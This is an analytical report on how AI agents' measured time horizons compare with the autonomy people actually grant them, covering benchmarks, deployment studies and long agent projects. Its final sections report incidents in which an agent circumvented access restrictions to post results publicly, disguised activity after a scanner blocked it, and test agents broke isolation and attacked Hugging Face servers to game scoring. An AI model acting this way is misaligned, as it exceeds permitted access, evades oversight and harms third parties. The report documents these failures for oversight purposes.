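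In at least one case, the private evidence gave a different impression from the public version. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

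## Differences between kinds of work

In OpenAI's research, agents completed 79% of monitoring tasks without help but only 25% of tasks involving inference code. Differences between whole fields are larger and help show what limits autonomy. If capability sets the limit, we would expect people to give agents the most independence in the fields where time horizons are longest. But if people mainly care whether mistakes are easy to catch or fix, an agent with a short horizon could run unattended for weeks, while one with a long horizon might need approval for every action.

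### Horizons outside software in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made the first broad comparison, using published scores from nine existing benchmarks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of METR's curve. In those cases, METR assumed roughly the average slope from its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce the score. Some of the human completion times were also rough. For contest mathematics, a METR researcher who had taken the exam four times estimated how long each question should take.

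Software, contest mathematics and science questions all had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use (operating websites and desktop programs) were growing at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

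Horizons didn't make sense for every kind of work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so METR gave no horizon for video. The best models' results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, also stopped depending on how long a question took a person. Even a reliable horizon for exam questions would be little help in predicting how long an agent could run a laboratory project.

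METR points out that none of these benchmarks covers much of what managers and nurses do, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Cybersecurity close behind software

Software horizons have since grown far beyond those figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on METR's updated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

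Cybersecurity is the other field with detailed estimates from 2026. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive security (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Import AI 452* gives Opus 4.6's horizon as 3.2 hours and reports that ten security professionals helped calibrate the estimates of how long people take on a new set of 291 tasks.

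METR's software horizon for Opus 4.6 was nearly four times as long as Lyptus's cybersecurity horizon for the model, but Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus reran the model's failures with ten million tokens. Some of that gain may come from the second try rather than the higher limit. Even so, the token limit could account for a good part of the apparent gap between cybersecurity and software.

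The choice of tasks matters too. An earlier paper, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models of spring 2025, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 24 minutes when Opus 4.6 came out ten months later, an eighth of what Lyptus measured. The earlier estimate was based on guessed human times rather than timings of experts, so the two figures probably aren't comparable.

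The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cyber tests and measures horizons at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Among newer models, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without the token limit, the newer models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon.

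AISI also has two simulated company networks for agents to attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts and on the other in three of ten. The agents started with access to the networks, which nobody was defending, so a real attack would be harder.

### Computer use and office work

Office work often means moving information between programs that an agent has to operate through a screen. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent submits an expense claim by reading a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through email and a bank account. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

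The benchmark has 108 such tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It earned 54.8% of the available points when partial progress counted, but a single mistake, such as the wrong amount on an expense claim, can make the result wrong even if the other steps are right. On an older version of the benchmark, where the median task takes about two minutes, the same model scored 83.5%.

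Neither result includes a time horizon, but METR's curve gives a rough estimate. Fitting the curve to the two scores, and assuming every task had the median length, gives Opus 4.8 a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes. METR's software horizon for the older Opus 4.6 was more than 40 times as long. The calculation combines two benchmarks, and the newer one deliberately includes situations that cause agents to make mistakes, so the horizon for ordinary office work could be longer.

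The original *OSWorld* paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents mostly handled individual actions well but forgot instructions, missed new information, skipped the final check, or guessed when they should have asked the user. Clicking is still a problem in some tests. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which tracks agents through more than 2,800 intermediate goals, lists click mistakes among the main ways they fail.

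Scores have risen since June, but it is unclear by how much, because the newer scores may include partial credit. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports 73% for an agent called Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these scores count only full completions, the horizon on this work had passed an hour and a half by late August. If they include partial credit, Sol was only about 8 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

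This kind of work is also hard to score automatically. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the scoring program had rejected a valid result, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. If *OSWorld 2.0* had the same error rates, correcting the errors would raise Opus 4.8's completion rate from 20.6% to about 30%. Scoring errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap with software.

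### A million actions by customers' agents

Anthropic's February study also covered 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending an email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Agents also worked in customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, but none of these fields accounted for more than a few percent of them.

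Counting actions exaggerates software's share of jobs, so these figures may not show that people use agents most where horizons are longest. Suppose a coding agent makes 60 calls to fix a bug, while a customer-service agent makes three to answer a complaint. If each kind of work produced half the calls, agents would answer 20 complaints for every bug they fixed. Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions, so it doesn't know how many jobs they represent or how long the agents ran.

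Claude classified each call from its context. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for an instruction to the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, outside the data Anthropic can see.

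A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Classification errors probably don't explain the whole difference. If the true rate were 67% for both, Claude would have to have wrongly identified human involvement in about three-fifths of the calls on simple tasks that had none, while making no such errors on complex tasks.

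Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may assign more of the complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible. Anthropic's two examples of complex tasks, writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws, also have results that are fairly easy to test. Someone who asks for a compiler can let the agent work, then test whether the compiler produces working programs.

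### Ten steps before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found much tighter limits on companies' own agents. It draws on a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, and focuses on 86 systems that were in use or in a final trial, in fields from banking to healthcare. Of the 60 systems with data on this, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five.

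Those systems date from April to November 2025, and the teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. The researchers found many of the respondents through their own professional networks. A step can be a quick search or a long calculation, so limits on steps can't be converted into minutes. Pan and colleagues are now auditing deployed systems directly, which should provide better evidence than builders' descriptions.

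The limits were often deliberate. Prototypes and systems still in research tended to allow more steps than systems in use, which suggests that teams reduce autonomy before giving an agent to users. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. For instance, an AI agent for insurance always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was necessary, and then identified risks. It chose how to do each part but couldn't change the order or the goal.

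Capability still mattered, since teams most often named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge. They also found that mistakes became more common as tasks got more complex, which often led them to add human checks. So some of the agents with tight limits may not have been good enough to run for longer.

The systems' output was also difficult to check. Of the 31 systems with data on evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge whether the output was right. Coding was a rare exception, because a team can compile a program and run its tests. The team behind the insurance agent might learn about a mistake only when a patient's approval was delayed or somebody lost money.

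Two of the agents worked on software, but one had much more freedom than the other. It moved programs to a newer version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It was the only agent in the 20 interviews that could explore freely, and it worked in an isolated copy of the system, where its changes had to pass automatic tests before going live. The other agent investigated outages and could only read data and write reports, so engineers made any repairs. The models' software horizons can't explain this difference, because both agents did software work. The Spark agent's mistakes could be caught before they affected anyone, while a bad repair during an outage might make the outage worse.

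### Horizon, checking and cost

The table compares kinds of work on all these factors. Claude scored groups of similar API calls from 1 to 10 on autonomy, meaning how independently the agent acted, and on how much harm a mistake could do. The entries for ease of checking are judgments rather than measurements. Empty cells mean the studies discussed here give no figure.

| Work | Measured horizon | Observed autonomy | Ease of checking | Cost of error |
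|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing software fixes | About a working week, for software generally | 4.8 | Tests catch many mistakes | 3.6 |
| Security attacks, many probably tests | 3.2 hours with a small token budget | 8.3 | The attack works or fails | 3.3 |
| Long computer-use tasks | About 17 minutes (rough estimate) | | Often needs a person | |
| Checking whether a system is healthy | | 8.0 | Easy | 1.1 |
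| Sending meeting reminders | | 7.6 | Easy | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | | 7.7 | Results are clear, but only afterwards | 2.2 |
| Moving chemicals in a laboratory | | 2.9 | Mistakes may appear too late | 4.8 |

A long horizon isn't necessary for high autonomy. Agents that checked systems or sent reminders scored much higher on autonomy than agents that released software fixes, although software has the longest measured horizon. Ease of checking and low cost fit the scores better, but the table can't prove that they matter more. Anthropic published only the groups that scored especially high on autonomy or risk. Leaving out groups that scored low on both makes it look as if safer work always gets more autonomy. In the full set of groups, most scored low on risk while autonomy varied widely, so low risk alone isn't enough for an agent to act independently.

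The monitoring agents show why the time an agent runs unattended can have little to do with its horizon. Suppose an agent checks a server every ten minutes for a month, and each check would take a person one minute. The agent does 4,320 checks without help, but each is only a one-minute task. If it gets 99.9% of them right, it makes about four mistakes in the month. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, so having a person watch every check would be wasteful. The same four mistakes might be unacceptable if a missed failure could shut down a hospital's records.

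A simple calculation puts the three explanations together:

expected loss per job = chance of failure × share of failures that checks miss × cost of a missed failure

A longer time horizon reduces how often an agent fails, but not the share of failures that are missed or the cost of each one. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of jobs and each missed failure costs $1,000. With no checks, the expected loss is $100 per job, so it's worth paying a person $25 to review each job if they catch most failures. If automatic tests already catch 95% of failures, the expected loss falls to $5 per job, and the same review costs more than it could save.

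Without tests, the agent would have to fail on only 0.5% of jobs to reduce the loss that much. On METR's curve, with the average slope for its own tasks, each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failure by about 1.8, so the horizon would have to be about 36 times as long. Good tests can therefore justify more autonomy than several generations of better models could. But real tests may catch far fewer than 95% of failures, as the hidden cases in OWE-Bench showed.

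Horizon and ease of checking are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a program can check. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues more broadly that agents get better results under conditions that software happens to meet and other fields meet to varying degrees. Automatic tests in software may therefore both lengthen the horizon and make people more willing to leave the agent alone. The horizon would then appear to explain autonomy even if users cared only about the tests.

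Evidence from law, medicine and finance could help separate the two explanations. Anthropic leaves open whether such fields will follow software, and notes that checking an agent's work in them may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. If agents start handling long legal tasks well but lawyers still review every page, autonomy is probably limited by the difficulty of checking or the consequences of a mistake. If lawyers review less as the agents improve, even though checking is no easier, capability was probably the main limit.

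## Growth rates of measured and exercised autonomy

If deployment keeps pace with capability, the work people give to agents should grow about as fast as the time horizon. Comparing growth rates avoids part of the trouble with units. If agents stay seven times as fast as people, run time and human task time grow at the same rate, and the factor of seven cancels out. The usual way to express the rate is

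doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(later value / earlier value)

On METR's current tasks, the time horizons of leading models have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. ErnestScribbler's checks showed that these growth rates are more reliable than the horizons.

Equal growth rates would not show that deployment has caught up with what agents can do in tests. If a five-hour horizon in tests and a 42-minute turn in use both doubled, the horizon would still be about seven times as long as the turn.

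### The longest Claude Code turns

The 99.9th-percentile turn in Anthropic's logs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September and early January. Growth from 25 to 45 minutes in 100 days gives

100 × 0.693 / ln(45/25) = 118 days

That is close to the 109 days (3.6 months) estimated with METR's first suite for models since 2024. At face value, the longest turns were growing about as fast as the horizon.

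Small changes to the inputs change this result. The two lengths are bounds, so the real growth was somewhat larger. For example, turns of 23 and 47 minutes would give a result of 97 days. The dates are also approximate. If they were 90 days apart, the result would be 106 days, and if they were 110 days apart, it would be 130.

Including the later decline changes the estimate more. If the 42-minute figure that Anthropic compared with METR's horizon describes mid-February, the turns took about 140 days to grow from 25 to 42 minutes, a doubling time of 187 days. Jellyfish's logs show no lasting growth after Opus 4.6 came out, whereas doubling every 118 days would have raised their 99.9th percentile by about 60% by late April.

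The median turn hardly changed in length, so it has no meaningful doubling time. Limited model capability probably doesn't explain the lack of growth. At a speed-up factor of 7, a 45-second turn covers about five minutes of human work, and by Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, tasks several times as long are barely harder for an AI. Users could therefore probably have asked for several times as much work per turn without needing a better model.

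### The size of Codex requests

The table applies the formula to Johnston and colleagues' shares of Codex users who made at least one request above a given length.

| Human task time | December 2025 | May 2026 | Doubling time of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 5.1 months |
| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 1.4 months |

Neither doubling time measures how fast the requests themselves are growing. A share can't rise above 100%, so its growth must slow as more users cross the threshold. A general move towards larger requests also has the biggest proportional effect on the rarest requests.

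If the logarithm of each user's largest monthly request follows a bell curve, the two shares determine the curve for each month. The median user's largest request then grows from about 38 minutes in December to 2 hours 32 minutes in May, doubling every 75 days. The May curve implies that 82% of users made a request over 30 minutes, close to the 80.6% that OpenAI reported.

A doubling time of 75 days is shorter than either of METR's, but more frequent use could explain much of the growth. If users had made 2.8 times as many requests with the same mix of sizes, the median user's largest request would have risen to about 1 hour 40 minutes. The remaining growth would be a doubling every eight months, far slower than the horizon grew. The data therefore don't show whether individual requests grew faster or slower than capability, nor do they show how many requests succeeded.

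### Why a doubled success rate is not a doubled horizon

OpenAI's internal estimates do include success. By these estimates, its agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46%. On METR's curve with a β of 0.8, this would mean that their horizon became 3.7 times as long. The growth implied by a doubling depends on the starting rate. Going from 1% to 2% would require a horizon only 2.4 times as long, while going from 40% to 80% would require one 9.4 times as long.

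The rates for tasks of four to eight hours, 13% in March and 35% in October, also allow an estimate of the slope. The table places each group at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones.

| Slope of the curve | Success rate | Horizon, March | Horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted separately each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
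| Fitted separately each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Fixed at β = 0.8 | 50% | 34 minutes | 2 hours 27 minutes | 3.3 months |
| Fixed at β = 0.8 | 80% | 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 3.3 months |

So the same four success rates are consistent with horizons that grew about as fast as METR's or with an 80% horizon that hardly grew. When the slope can vary, it falls from about 1.0 to 0.66, and the agents' success improves a lot on long tasks but much less on short ones.

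The 50% estimates are more trustworthy, because the 80% horizons lie far below the two-hour minimum in the data. The curve has two parameters and is fitted to only two groups, so it passes exactly through both success rates and no data remain to check it. Success rates for shorter tasks would help a great deal, and OpenAI's September report tracked several length groups. Sampling error could also matter. With 50 sessions, the minimum in that report, a measured rate of 35% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

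### Whether the gap widened from June to October

Naam argues that the gap between real work and forecasts is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than predicted.

METR's two doubling times imply that horizons should grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.6 in those four months. The table below compares this with OpenAI's horizons, assuming they grew at a steady rate from March to October.

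| Estimate of OpenAI's horizon | Growth in four months | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success, fitted slope | 1.2 times | Grows 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| 50% success, fitted slope | 1.7 times | Grows 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Either success rate, fixed slope | 2.3 times | Between 17% smaller and 13% larger |

Naam's claim is therefore plausible at 80% success, but the evidence for it at 50% is weaker. Impossible tasks could also exaggerate the change. If 15% of the tasks in each month were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would double about every 7 months instead of every 19. The gap would still grow, but by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

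A bigger problem is that METR's suite had become unreliable for the best models before the period Naam's comparison covers. Naam compares internal estimates with projections, so the gap between them could widen because the projections rise too fast. That would support Naam's criticism of the forecasts, but it wouldn't show that people were using less of what agents could do.

OpenAI also restricted its research environment during those months. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with significant new restrictions. From 7 August, researchers had to run the Astra model in higher-security environments. An agent that loses access to a system may need help with a job it could have finished alone in June. OpenAI doesn't report how much these restrictions affected success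 rates, but they could have slowed the growth of the internal horizon without any change in the models' ability.

### Why usage and capability can grow at different rates

New users can hide growth among existing ones, and changes in what people delegate can push the measured rates in either direction. Faster models matter too, because they shorten turns. If the speed-up factor is growing, its rate combines with that of run time as follows:

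1 / doubling time of human work = 1 / doubling time of run time + 1 / doubling time of speed-up factor

If the longest turns double in length every 118 days and agents become twice as fast in a year, the work done in those turns, measured by how long it would take a human, would double every 89 days. The speed figure is invented, but a change of that size would move the estimate from near the slow end of METR's range to the fast end.

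New defaults can change exercised autonomy suddenly, as when Claude Code stopped asking users to approve most actions. Turns might even have become shorter, if their measured length had previously included time spent waiting for approval.

A test that is too easy also makes the growth rate of capability uncertain. METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, imply that the time horizon doubled roughly every two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that, even if the Opus 4.5 estimate was exact, growth could have been anything from zero to a doubling every three weeks. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours.

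### Heavy users, typical users and AI company staff

The next table applies the doubling-time formula to measures that cover different groups. For daily run time, we assume that the growth Johnston and colleagues report for all three groups covers the same 65 days, from 7 April to 11 June 2026.

| Group | Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Codex users, 99th percentile | Daily agent run time | 50% in 65 days | 111 days |
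| Organisations' Codex users, 99th percentile | Daily agent run time | 25% in 65 days | 202 days |
| OpenAI employees, 99th percentile | Daily agent run time | 88% in 65 days | 71 days |
| Claude Code users, typical task | Estimated value of the task | 25% in 7 months | 22 months |
| Anthropic staff | Sessions per human intervention | 64% in 4 months | 5.6 months |
| OpenAI researchers, median | Daily value of agent use | 62% in a month | 1.4 months |

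Among outside customers, run time grows at closest to METR's rate for the heaviest users. Its doubling time is within METR's range of 89 to 131 days for individuals and longer for organisations. However, a person who goes from four parallel agents to six has 50% more run time even if no job gets longer. Running more agents in parallel doesn't affect the length of the longest Claude Code turns, which grew at about METR's rate until January. Their growth rate is lower if the later decline is included.

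Typical use has grown much more slowly than measured horizons. Anthropic estimated the value of Claude Code tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings, and found that the value of the typical task rose about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. At METR's doubling times, horizons would have grown three- to fivefold in the same seven months. Value rose in almost every kind of work, so a shift towards better-paid kinds can't explain the whole increase. Price is only a rough guide to hours, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

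The length of typical tasks can grow slowly even if people trust agents. Developers still have typing errors to fix and code to understand, and a better model doesn't make those jobs longer. Typical use could therefore keep falling behind the horizon even if everyone handed over each large job as soon as an agent could do it.

AI company staff have increased their use fastest, but different measures give very different rates. At Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If sessions contained the same amount of work throughout, the work done per intervention doubled every 5.6 months, which is slower than METR's trend. If sessions got larger, the actual growth was faster than this estimate.

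At OpenAI, the value of the median researcher's daily agent use rose 62% between September and October. OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that a switch to more expensive models may explain part of such increases. On OpenAI's chart, spending had already climbed from around $150 a day in June and early July to about $600 by late August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, staff may have delegated more as soon as they got a stronger model, but a higher price per token would also have raised spending for the same work.

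Even so, OpenAI's researchers seem to be increasing their use of agents faster than the agents are improving at finishing long tasks alone. Daily agent run time among the company's heaviest users doubled in 71 days, while the internal 50% horizon took between 3.3 and 5 months to double. Running more agents at once can explain the difference, because it adds run time without requiring any agent to complete a longer task.

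## Reports of very long runs and of agents exceeding their permission

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 had worked on a programming job at the Japanese company Rakuten, "running independently for 7 hours". Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the new model had stayed focused for more than 30 hours. A commenter in a forum thread started by tdko noted that METR's 50% horizons for the two models were only 80 and 113 minutes.

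### How a 30-hour run fits a two-hour horizon

Another commenter in the thread objected that anyone could make a model work for 30 hours by running it slowly enough. This is a fair point about clock time, but Fortune (2025) reports that the model built an entire software application with minimal oversight during the run. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, another news report, puts the result at about 11,000 lines of code.

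Writing 11,000 lines once would take about 35 minutes, assuming ten tokens per line and the 52.8 tokens per second quoted earlier for Opus 5. The agent presumably spent most of the other 29 hours reading, testing, rewriting and waiting. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, notes that Anthropic gave no specific details of the tasks, so outsiders can't estimate how long a person would have needed.

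Companies also choose which runs to announce. Suppose each job would have taken a person as long as it took the agent. On METR's curve, with the β of 0.8 used earlier, Opus 4 would complete 21% of seven-hour tasks and Sonnet 4.5 would complete 10% of 30-hour tasks. A company that tried ten different 30-hour jobs with Sonnet 4.5 could then expect about one success to announce. With a constant hazard, Sonnet 4.5's chance of completing any one 30-hour task would be about one in 60,000, so on that model the announced 30-hour job must have been much easier than its length suggests.

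Building the application may well have been easier than METR's long tasks. Unlike those tasks, an application usually divides into features that an agent can build and test one at a time. If a test fails within seconds of a mistake, the agent can fix the mistake before building on it. Other work lacks such quick feedback. For example, METR's January note puts Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

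The seven-hour run also included some human help. An Anthropic case study describes what is apparently the same run, in which a Rakuten engineer asked Claude to add a feature to vLLM, an open-source program with 12.5 million lines of code. The engineer wrote no code during the seven hours but "provided occasional guidance", which METR's tests don't allow.

### A compiler in two weeks

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives much more detail about a software project from early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

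Whenever an agent finished a piece of work, the harness started a new session with an empty context, so no single agent worked for two weeks. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions. Sixteen agents running nonstop for two weeks would total 5,376 hours, so the average session can't have lasted much more than 2 hours 45 minutes. The agents passed information between sessions through progress files and the code itself.

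Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks and worked mostly on the tests and the software around the agents, which he kept changing during the project. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that stopped agents from saving changes that broke existing code. Later, all 16 agents got stuck fixing the same bugs in compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files in each test, so that the agents could look for different bugs in the rest. Nobody approved individual steps, but the agents might have stayed stuck without these changes.

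The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. The agents had worked towards many of these tests and programs, so the compiler would probably do worse on other code. Carlini reports that it builds many projects but not all, and that its output runs slower than GCC's with all optimisations turned off. It still calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026).

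Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini was willing to leave all of the models alone, so these results suggest that the models' ability had been limiting the project, although the harness may also have improved.

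### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude agents translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents finished in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's software, reports that the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

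Anthropic reports that the agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote about six billion output tokens. A single agent writing 52.8 tokens per second would need 3.6 years to produce that many, so the 11 days are better evidence of how well the work could be divided among agents than of how long one agent can keep working. At the $20 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5 output, the output alone would cost $120,000, and input tokens would add to that.

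The software, Prove2Me, made the work easy to share. It keeps a map of which mathematical statements depend on which, so one agent can prove a statement while others use it in their own proofs. The map seems to have been essential. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, says that agents in earlier attempts lost track of the project as it grew. Code from those attempts makes up only about 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate.

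According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents had a human proof to follow. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been working on a Lean proof of the same theorem, identifies it as a 1995 account of the original argument. Translating it into Lean was an enormous job, but the agents didn't have to come up with the proof themselves.

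| | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Output tokens | 140 million | About 6 billion |
| Human guidance | Goal, tests and changes to the harness | Theorem statement, harness and comments on priorities |
| How people checked the result | Test suites and building real programs | Lean checked every step, and a program compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |

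The mathematical result is much easier to trust than the compiler, because Lean checks the whole proof, while tests cover only some of the programs a compiler might be given. Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, but here people only had to check one famous line.

That check is harder when a project has many statements. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 agent runs to translate a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean in a week, for roughly $100,000. At one point the agents wrote a faulty definition and went on to prove any result that happened to be true under it, and Lean accepted the proofs. The researchers spot-checked the key statements but acknowledge that some may still not match the book. They also paused the run several times to have other agents diagnose problems, and about half of the input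 tokens went to agents cut off by restarts.

People can still guide AI agents through a long project. Agents also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report of months of repeated work guided by an expert.

One checked success is enough to prove that a team of agents can finish a project of this size with very little human direction, but estimating how often similar projects would succeed requires a count of all attempts, including unreported ones. Carlini and Anthropic mention some earlier failures, which most announcements don't. Both projects were also unusually well suited to agents, because a computer could check the work constantly and many agents could work at once.

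### A result posted where it should not have been

The persistence that lets an agent work for days can also lead it to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that METR also used. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access and then posted them there. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions.

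OpenAI quickly removed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing.

OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. Its pre-deployment tests had also missed this behaviour. But OpenAI had limited access to the model and was monitoring its use, so staff noticed the problems and paused access. They then added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and everything they missed was minor. This is encouraging, although the replays came from failures OpenAI already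 knew about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious incident happened in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers a test that launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July.

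OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

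Many of the agents had been mistakenly given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and their written reasoning shows they knew this was outside their task. The effort was pointless because they had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

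OpenAI ran the test with the protections from its public products switched off, and without the monitors that read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work. People also missed several chances to step in. One team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. The Next Web reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

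Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

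The METR investigators had six days on site. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had no access to a small part of the activity. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's own account confirms the main events.

### Outrunning supervision

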